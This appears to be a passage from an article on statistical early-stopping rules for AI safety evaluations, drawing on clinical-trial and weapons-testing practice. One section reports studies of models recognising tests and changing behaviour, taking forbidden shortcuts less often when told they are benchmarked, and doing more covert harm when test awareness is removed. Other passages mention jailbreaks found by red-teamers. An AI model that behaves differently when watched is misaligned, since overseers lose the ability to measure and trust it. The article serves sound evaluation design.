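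Tests are exchangeable if every ordering of the same results is equally probable. A single harmful output among 100 is as likely to occur at prompt 3 as at prompt 93. The prompts can differ in difficulty, as long as their order is unrelated to it. In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti proved that an exchangeable series of unlimited length has the same probabilities as independent draws at one unknown rate. The beta-binomial formula uses that model, so its predictions can be wrong if something changes between the first prompt and the last.

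### Prompts sorted by difficulty

Suppose 50 prompts in the running example are easy for a model to handle safely and 50 are hard. One model produces harmful outputs on 1% of the easy prompts and 19% of the hard ones, so its average harm rate is an unacceptable 10%. The order of the prompts makes no difference if all 100 run, but it matters a lot if there is an interim look after 50.

| Order of the prompts | Chance of passing if all 100 run | Chance of passing with the look |
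|---|---|---|
| Easy first | 5.0% | 61% |
| Shuffled | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Hard first | 5.0% | 2.6% |

When the easy prompts come first, the model has a 61% chance of a clean first half, and the evaluator then passes it without running any hard prompts. Putting the hard prompts first instead adds false fails. A model that produces harmful outputs on 4% of the hard prompts and none of the easy ones has an average rate of 2%. It fails the full run 1.4% of the time, but 4.9% of the time if the hard prompts come first and the evaluator checks the results halfway through.

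### Testers, tools and models that change

The harm rate can also change even when the requests stay equally hard. Kaur points out that the measured rate depends on the testing procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method as well as the model. In a red-team campaign, the procedure keeps changing because the testers learn.

The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* indicates how long this learning takes. AISI's red-teamers needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models, but several hours in a later one. An interim look after the first hour would have shown the older model's failure but not the newer one's. Failures in such a campaign don't arrive at a steady rate, since there may be almost none before the red-teamers find the jailbreak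 and a great many after.

Practice can also make a tester's attacks less varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed an automated red-teamer through three runs of 12 rounds. By round 12, the average difference in meaning between attempts at the same request had fallen by 37% in two runs and 39% in the third, while the success rate stayed above its starting level. An early pass overstates safety when later attempts are more likely to succeed. If later attempts are also more alike, a series of failures among them is weaker evidence of safety than the same number of failures would have been at the start.

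The early rounds showed little sign that the attempts would become less varied. In two of Tava's runs, the attempts first became more varied, and no run met the criterion for reduced variety at the checks after rounds 4 and 8. Tava decided to end the training partly for budget reasons, after interim measurements had crossed the target in every run. The paper calls its confidence intervals nominal because their stated coverage doesn't account for the choice of when to stop.

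New tools can change results more abruptly than practice does. In AISI's hacking tests, larger token budgets let agents complete much longer tasks. If an evaluator raises the budget after prompt 50, the first 50 results show only what the model could do with the smaller budget. The calculation for sorted prompts also applies, with "easy" and "hard" replaced by "old tool" and "new tool".

The model itself may change during testing. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but its observations dated from September 23 and concerned an early snapshot of the model. If an evaluator runs half a test suite on a snapshot and half on the release version, the combined count doesn't measure either version. When the update strengthens the safeguards, a forecast from the first half is too pessimistic and more likely to produce a false fail than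 a false pass. An update that makes the model more capable, or more willing to help, can have the opposite effect.

### Early stopping in weapon compatibility tests

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, studied how wrong the assumptions can be before early stopping becomes unreliable. They did so because testing whether an aircraft and its weapons are compatible is slow and expensive. In *Measuring the Robustness of Predictive Probability for Early Stopping in Experimental Design*, Ries, Sieck and colleagues (2023) simulated experiments with continuous measurements, which researchers had studied less than yes-or-no results. They found early stopping "reasonably robust to minor assumption violations", especially with only a few interim looks at the data.

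In an earlier presentation, *Exploring the Robustness of Bayesian Adaptive Design of Experiments*, Ries (2022) varied the distribution of the data, the size of the true effect and the planned number of tests, then counted how often the decision to stop early was correct. The planned number of tests mattered little. Early decisions were generally reliable when the effect was large, though less so for some distributions than for others, and inaccurate when it was small. Ries concluded that early stopping is justifiable when the true effect is large and may otherwise be unreliable.

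Ries and colleagues also reanalyzed a completed experiment on whether a weapon's release from an aircraft met its specifications. Early stopping would have saved 33% of the runs. The later journal version, *Measuring the robustness of predictive probability for early stopping in two-group comparisons*, adds a comparison with conditional power. Outsiders can't check the reanalysis because the weapon data are proprietary, as Ries and colleagues state in the journal version.

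In a safety evaluation, the effect size is the distance between the model's true harm rate and the limit. It is sensible to stop early only when that distance is large, but this advice is hard to follow because the evaluator is running the tests to measure that distance. The distance observed so far is a poor substitute when the prompts are changing. The model with the sorted prompts looks furthest from the limit just before the hard prompts begin. A change from 1% to 19% is also far from minor, and it differs from the problems Ries varied, which were mistaken assumptions about a process that stays the same.

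### Which repairs work

Shuffling the prompts fully fixes the problem of sorted prompts and takes almost no effort. But red-teamers who base each attempt on the last can't shuffle, because their later prompts haven't been written yet. Shuffling also can't correct for a new tool or a model update introduced partway through the campaign. An evaluator who gets a better tool midway can at least rerun a random sample of the earlier attempts with it to find out how much their clean results depended on the old tool.

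Requiring a minimum number of tests before the first look has limited value. It guards against a lucky start, but *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026) notes that predictive rules are already less sensitive to random fluctuations early in a study. In the running example, an early pass takes at least 38 harmless outputs under the uniform prior, so a minimum of 30 would never delay one. A minimum does help if testers do most of their learning before the first look. For a red-team campaign, it should be set in hours of work rather than prompts, based on how long skilled testers needed to break comparable models. AISI's figure for this time rose about 40-fold between generations, so a minimum based on older models may be much too short.

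An evaluator who knows that a change is coming can make a separate prediction for each phase. Suppose a better tool will arrive after prompt 50, and the first 50 outputs are harmless. If the evaluator uses a new uniform prior for the second phase, every number of harmful outputs from 0 to 50 is equally probable. Six of those 51 numbers lead to a pass, so the predictive probability is 6/51, or 0.118, instead of 0.987. It reaches 0.95 only after another 19 harmless outputs.

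This works well for the model whose harm rate rises from 1% to 19%. If the evaluator checks the results only once, after those 19 prompts, and can stop early only to pass the model, the false-pass rate is 5.6% instead of 61%. The evaluator still skips the last 31 prompts when the model is clean. But the evaluator has to know about the second phase in advance. If the tool arrives unexpectedly, testing may already have stopped. If red-teamers improve gradually, there is no clear boundary between phases.

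Giving early results less weight doesn't require a boundary. The next table shows how the predictive probability changes with the weight each of the first 50 outputs gets in the forecast for the second half, assuming all 50 are harmless.

| Weight of each early result | Predictive probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 0.927 |
| 0.1 | 0.511 |
| 0 | 0.118 |

Any weight below about 0.6 prevents the early pass. The results provide no basis for choosing a weight, because 50 clean outputs contain no trend to measure. Discounting also treats increases and decreases in the harm rate alike, although practice and better tools mostly raise it.

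An evaluator who expects results to change in one direction can include that change in the prediction. Medical researchers face a similar problem with drugs that take time to work, because interim results come partly from the period before the benefit appears. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) predicts the results of such trials using a prior based on expert judgment, and proposes the method only for stopping trials that are unlikely to succeed. Red-teamers could likewise estimate from past campaigns how much their success rate usually rises. The forecast would then depend on that estimate, which is a good reason to use the forecast only to fail a model early, and to be careful even then if the model's safeguards might improve.

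Restarting is the right response when the model changes, because outputs from the old version are evidence about a different model. But a restart requires a whole new evaluation and gives the developer another chance to pass. A model with a 10% harm rate passes the running example 5.8% of the time. If the developer makes a trivial change after every fail and gets up to five attempts with fresh prompts, the chance of passing rises to 26%. An evaluator who allows restarts should limit their number in advance and publish the abandoned runs. If only the tool changes, a restart discards more evidence than necessary, because a harmful output produced with the old tool still shows what the model can do.

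### A model that recognizes the test

None of these repairs helps if the model recognizes the whole evaluation and behaves differently because of it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

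Those scores measure how well a model can tell that it is being tested when someone asks, not how often it considers the question unprompted. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a more direct measure from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored them. Awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Counting only the cases in which a model mentions the test would give a much lower figure. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

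It is less clear how much this changes behavior, and cheema's complaint is that the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The outside evidence is mixed:

- Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of the test, and less when researchers added it.
- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a test environment, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%.
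- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved *less* safely in OpenAI's evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

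The second and third results may be related, since peralice's added line told the model what the benchmark measured. The 27-point effect is probably not typical, because the experiment took only a couple of days and peralice chose the wording that had looked most revealing in earlier work. But it illustrates why more tests of the same kind don't help. An evaluator who ran that environment a million times with the added line would estimate the rate very precisely at about 7%, and would not learn that it was 34% without the line.

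The harm rate observed on n prompts is the rate in ordinary use, plus a shift caused by recognition of the test, plus chance error. The variance of the chance error is proportional to 1/n. The shift is the same on every prompt, so averaging doesn't reduce it, and the whole suite is effectively a single template. Shuffling the prompts doesn't help, because every order contains the same shift.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe, with no harmful outputs at all, or unsafe, with a 10% harm rate in ordinary use. An unsafe model has a 20% chance of recognizing the test suite and behaving harmlessly throughout. The table gives the chance that the model is unsafe given a run with no harmful outputs.

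| Harmless outputs in a row | If the model can't recognize the test | If there is a 20% chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 32% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 17% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 17% |

After about 50 prompts, further clean results are almost worthless. Kaur makes the same point using information theory. If a model adopts one policy for the whole test, the evaluator sees every result through that policy, which limits what they can learn about the model no matter how many results they collect.

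This problem does not show up in the predictive probability. If a model behaves well on every test prompt, the later results resemble the earlier ones, so the forecast of a pass is correct and stopping early gives the same verdict as the full run. The tests are still not exchangeable with ordinary use, even though they are exchangeable with one another. The forecast itself can also be wrong if the model recognizes the test only partway through, as an agent might during a long task.

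Changing the tests helps. An evaluator can use *EvalDetectBench* to find which parts of a suite are easiest to recognize as tests, and compare the model's behavior on those parts with its behavior on the rest. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. This second approach requires access to the model's internals, which most outside evaluators don't have.

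When a model has recognized the test, its harmful outputs deserve more weight than its harmless ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it believes it is in a simulation. An early fail can therefore still be reasonable, although Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that it may overstate how harmful the model is in ordinary use. An early pass is much harder to justify. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, one outside evaluator declined to issue any alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation, an outcome that a rule limited to "pass" or "fail" cannot record.

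## Where to set the thresholds, and who may stop the evaluation

Even with a sound forecast, someone must still decide how certain the verdict must be before testing stops. The running example uses round numbers, 0.95 and 0.05, as its thresholds. Setting them symmetrically assumes that wrongly passing a model is no worse than wrongly failing one.

### Thresholds from costs

Suppose, using invented figures, that the last 50 prompts would cost $2,000 to run and grade. Passing a model that the full run would have failed costs $1 million on average, mostly in harm to other people. Failing a model that the full run would have passed costs $20,000 in delay and unnecessary repairs. P is the predictive probability of passing.

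| Choice | Expected cost | Cheaper than finishing when |
|---|---|---|
| Pass now | (1 − P) × $1,000,000 | P is above 0.998 |
| Fail now | P × $20,000 | P is below 0.10 |
| Run the remaining tests | $2,000 | |

These thresholds rule out an early pass at the halfway look. Even if all 50 outputs are harmless, the model has a 1.25% chance of failing the full run, so passing it early would save $2,000 at an expected cost of about $12,500. With four harmful outputs, the model has a 10.7% chance of passing the full run, so failing it early would have an expected cost of about $2,140, slightly more than the cost of finishing. Five harmful outputs justify an early fail. The original thresholds of 0.95 and 0.05 would be correct if a wrong pass and a wrong fail each cost $40,000.

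The thresholds also tighten as testing goes on, because stopping saves less money. At $40 a prompt and $1 million for a wrong pass, a model with no harmful outputs qualifies for an early pass after 65 prompts, compared with 38 under the fixed threshold of 0.95. If a wrong pass costs $1 billion, the model qualifies after 89. A thousandfold increase in that cost delays the early pass by only 24 prompts, which helps because nobody can estimate the cost of a catastrophe to within a factor of ten.

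This rule still stops too soon because it compares stopping now only with running every remaining prompt, when the evaluator could also run a few more and then decide. After 65 harmless outputs, an immediate pass has an expected cost of $1,281 and finishing costs $1,400, so the rule passes the model. Suppose instead that the evaluator runs ten more prompts, passes the model if all ten outputs are harmless, and otherwise finishes the suite. The expected cost is about $653: $400 for the ten prompts, $132 for the chance of having to finish, and $121 for the remaining risk of a wrong pass. To find the best rule, the evaluator works backward from prompt 100 and picks the option with the lowest expected cost at every possible count, including running one more prompt.

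The uniform prior would make the rule fail every model without testing it. Under that prior, a model has only a 6% chance of passing before the first prompt, and failing it immediately would cost about $1,190 on average, compared with $4,000 for the full suite. A pessimistic prior guards against early passes but makes early fails far too easy. Under the Beta(1, 19) prior, the initial chance of passing is 66% and testing goes ahead. In its January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials, the FDA describes a suitable pairing of skeptical priors to restrain early stopping for success and enthusiastic priors to restrain early stopping for futility.

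Using a threshold as high as 0.998 also requires a lot of trust in the statistical model. At the halfway look, a correlation of 0.1 between variants of the same template raised the risk of a reversal from 1.3% to 5.3%. An evaluator who ignored the correlation would underestimate the expected loss from an early pass by a factor of four.

Whoever chooses the cost figures may not bear the costs. A developer pays for the tests and for any delay, but most of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on others. If the developer counts only $50,000 of the $1 million, the threshold for an early pass drops from 0.998 to 0.96. An evaluator should therefore publish the assumed costs along with the thresholds, and someone other than the developer should set the cost of a wrong pass.

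### Binding and advisory thresholds

Trial statisticians disagree about whether a study that reaches a futility threshold must stop. Gallo and Roychoudhury favor non-binding thresholds, which are common in current practice. They treat reaching a threshold as a signal for the people in charge to review everything they know and decide whether they have a good reason to continue. If the study continues, the people in charge can still stop it before the planned end after reviewing more data.

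A futility threshold is non-binding in the statistical sense only if the designer keeps the final standard as strict as it would be without futility looks. Suppose a designer fails every model with three or more harmful outputs in its first 50 and, because this lowers the chance of wrongly passing a model, raises the final limit from five harmful outputs to six. With no early passes, a model with a 10% harm rate passes 5.5% of the time if the evaluator always follows the early-fail rule, but 11.7% of the time if the evaluator ignores it. If the designer leaves the limit at five, the model passes at most 5.8% of the time whether or not the evaluator follows the rule.

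Binding thresholds let the designer calculate both error rates exactly and relax the final standard to recover some of the good treatments that futility looks reject. They also protect against reluctance to quit. Ellenberg and Shaw observe in *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility* that investigators and sponsors are unwilling to abandon a trial after putting so much work and money into it.

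But their examples mostly favor judgment. The threshold for futility is usually a conditional power of 10% to 20%. In a trial of methotrexate to prevent heart disease, conditional power was 28%, yet the monitoring board recommended stopping, partly because similar drugs had shown much smaller effects than the trial was designed to find. In a heart failure trial, the predictive probability at the halfway point was 28% with a prior based on an earlier successful trial, and below 0.01% with a prior that gave equal weight to a wide range of effects. People have to judge which prior deserves more trust, because a fixed threshold can't determine that.

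In another case, the lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 stopped for futility at a conditional power of about 10%, but the final analysis showed a significant benefit. The interim analysis had used the investigators' assessments of whether the cancer had progressed, while the final one used a central committee's assessments and included further follow-up. A safety evaluation could go wrong in the same way if a model grades the outputs for the interim analysis and human experts later correct the grades.

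An advisory rule for early fails suits safety evaluations well. A developer who wants to continue can pay for the remaining tests, which lets some acceptable models that started badly go on to pass. Continuing can't raise the false-pass rate above what the design allows, as long as the designer didn't count on early fails to lower that rate.

Early passes are different because the developer wants them. An evaluator can safely decline an early pass and keep testing, as long as the final count decides the verdict. Granting an early pass below the threshold adds false passes. The table applies to a single interim check after 50 independent prompts, with no early fails.

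| Lowest predictive probability accepted | Harmful outputs allowed in the first 50 | Chance of passing at a 10% harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.987 | 0 | 6.0% |
| 0.902 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 0.671 | 2 | 13.4% |

An evaluator under pressure, especially near a launch date, could easily decide that 0.902 is close enough to 0.95. That would save the developer money but lower the standard, so the threshold for an early pass should be a binding minimum. Ignoring an early fail is less of a concern because it costs the developer money and leaves the final standard intact. But if the party running the evaluation would benefit from a fail, as a competitor might, the threshold for an early fail should be binding too.

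### What the FDA asks of Bayesian designs

The FDA's draft guidance, which is not legally binding, mainly covers the final analysis of drug trials but also addresses interim decisions. It recommends that before a trial begins, sponsors (the companies or institutions responsible for it) state the criteria for success at every decision point. A typical criterion is that the probability of a treatment effect larger than *a* must exceed *c*, and the sponsor should justify both numbers.

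The draft describes several ways to set these thresholds. A sponsor can adjust the criterion until the one-sided false-positive rate is acceptable, normally 2.5%. If the prior accurately summarizes the existing evidence, the sponsor can instead interpret the posterior probability directly and ask whether the remaining chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough. A third option is to minimize expected loss, counting the harm of approving a useless drug and of rejecting a useful one. The dollar example applied the same reasoning to stopping.

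Whichever method they use, sponsors should report how often the design would reach wrong conclusions. If this requires simulation, they should cover the plausible range of assumptions and supply the code. They should also fix and justify the prior in advance, then show how the results change under reasonable alternatives. The FDA warns that a design is more sensitive to the prior at an early interim look, when the sample is small. An evaluator would also save the most by stopping at that point.

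The two main ways of measuring errors can give very different figures. The false-pass rate is the chance that an unsafe model passes. The FDA points out that in a Bayesian framework, a false positive is conditional on a positive conclusion, which here means measuring the share of passing models that are unsafe. Suppose every model submitted to the running example has a harm rate of either 2% or 10%. With the original look at prompt 50, about 1.5% of passing models are unsafe if one submitted model in five is unsafe, and about 19% are if four in five are. The false-pass rate is 5.9% in both cases.

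*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) notes that the effect of tying Bayesian rules to conventional error rates is not well understood. It cites the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues that decision-makers need the probability that a treatment works, and that mixing the two approaches causes confusion. Harrell is right that decision-makers would most like to know this kind of probability. In a safety evaluation, it is the probability that the model is safe, which depends on the share of unsafe models among those submitted. That share is usually unknown, and a developer has an interest in assuming that it is low. An evaluator should therefore report the false-pass rate, and can also give the probability that the model is safe, calculated under several stated assumptions about that share.

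### Monitoring committees and embedded evaluators

In many clinical trials, a data monitoring committee reviews the interim results. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) describes the committee as an independent body, convened by the sponsor, whose main job is to recommend whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision. According to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), FDA regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research.

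The FDA advises data monitoring committees to keep minutes of every meeting, with separate minutes for open and closed sessions, and can ask for copies after the trial, according to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*. In closed sessions, members can discuss results that the sponsor hasn't seen. Keeping interim results from the developer would be useful in AI testing too, because a developer who sees the running score can press to stop the evaluation while the score is favorable, or update the model after a bad start.

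Copying the arrangement exactly would let the developer take an early pass against the committee's advice, because the committee only recommends. For AI evaluations, an early pass should require both meeting the threshold and getting the committee's consent. The committee wouldn't need a veto over continuing, because further testing under the original verdict rule adds no false passes.

Some AI companies have recently given outsiders much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access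 to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and tell readers where those conclusions depended on redacted material.

OpenAI announced its program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. The four participating organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each have a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the mechanisms meant to control them. The team has limited access but may explain the limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*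 describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the program falls short of the promise.

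Neither program appears to give outsiders a say over when a series of tests ends. The known terms deal mainly with access, scope, redaction and publication. OpenAI's protocol has a procedure for resolving disputes, which might cover disagreements about stopping. Even without a say over stopping, an embedded evaluator could check the logs to see how often staff looked at the results and whether they followed the stopping rule. Transluce's review of internal evaluations would be a natural place to start these checks. But a monitoring committee could prevent a premature pass that a reviewer who found it after release could only report.

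### A stopping protocol

An evaluator can put all this into practice by making the following decisions in order, with the first six finished before testing begins.

1. **Verdict rule.** State how many harmful outputs the model may produce, what true harm rate would be unacceptable and who grades the outputs. Use the same grading at every look and at the end. Allow "no verdict" as an outcome, for cases in which the model appears to recognize the test.
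2. **Planned maximum.** Choose N so that the full run has an acceptable false-pass rate, before considering any savings.
3. **Unit of analysis.** Decide whether the independent unit is a prompt, a template or a whole red-team campaign, and record how many the suite contains. Shuffle or interleave the templates.
4. **Looks.** Fix their number and timing. Between looks, hide the running score from anyone who can stop the evaluation or change the model. If the testers are still learning, set the first look by hours of work instead of by prompts.
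5. **Thresholds.** Derive them from published costs, allowing for later looks. Use a pessimistic prior for early passes and an optimistic one for early fails. Make the early pass a binding minimum and the early fail advisory, and name the people who will decide.
6. **Simulations.** Run the whole procedure on thousands of imaginary models with an unacceptable harm rate. Repeat this with several correlations between variants, and with harm rates that rise partway through. Assume that the developer will ignore every early fail and accept every early pass. If the false-pass rate is too high in a plausible scenario, remove looks or raise the threshold for an early pass.
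7. **Trial period.** Calculate the stopping decision at each look but run every test anyway, as optstop's shadow mode allows, and count how often the full run would have reversed an early verdict. At the 5% level, 59 independent early passes that would all have stood rule out a reversal rate of 5%, but ruling out 0.2%, which a threshold of 0.998 implies, would take about 1,500. A trial period can therefore expose a bad rule but can't confirm such a high threshold, so the evaluator should keep running some evaluations to the end after adopting the rule.
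8. **Report.** Publish every look, including those after which testing continued. A draft international guideline on adaptive trials already asks for the actual number and timing of interim analyses and for records of the monitoring committee's deliberations, according to RAPS's *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors*. An AI evaluator should add the counts, the predictive probability under each prior, and the reason for any decision to override the rule. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's report were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. A list of looks and counts would rarely do that, so a company would need a specific reason to withhold it.
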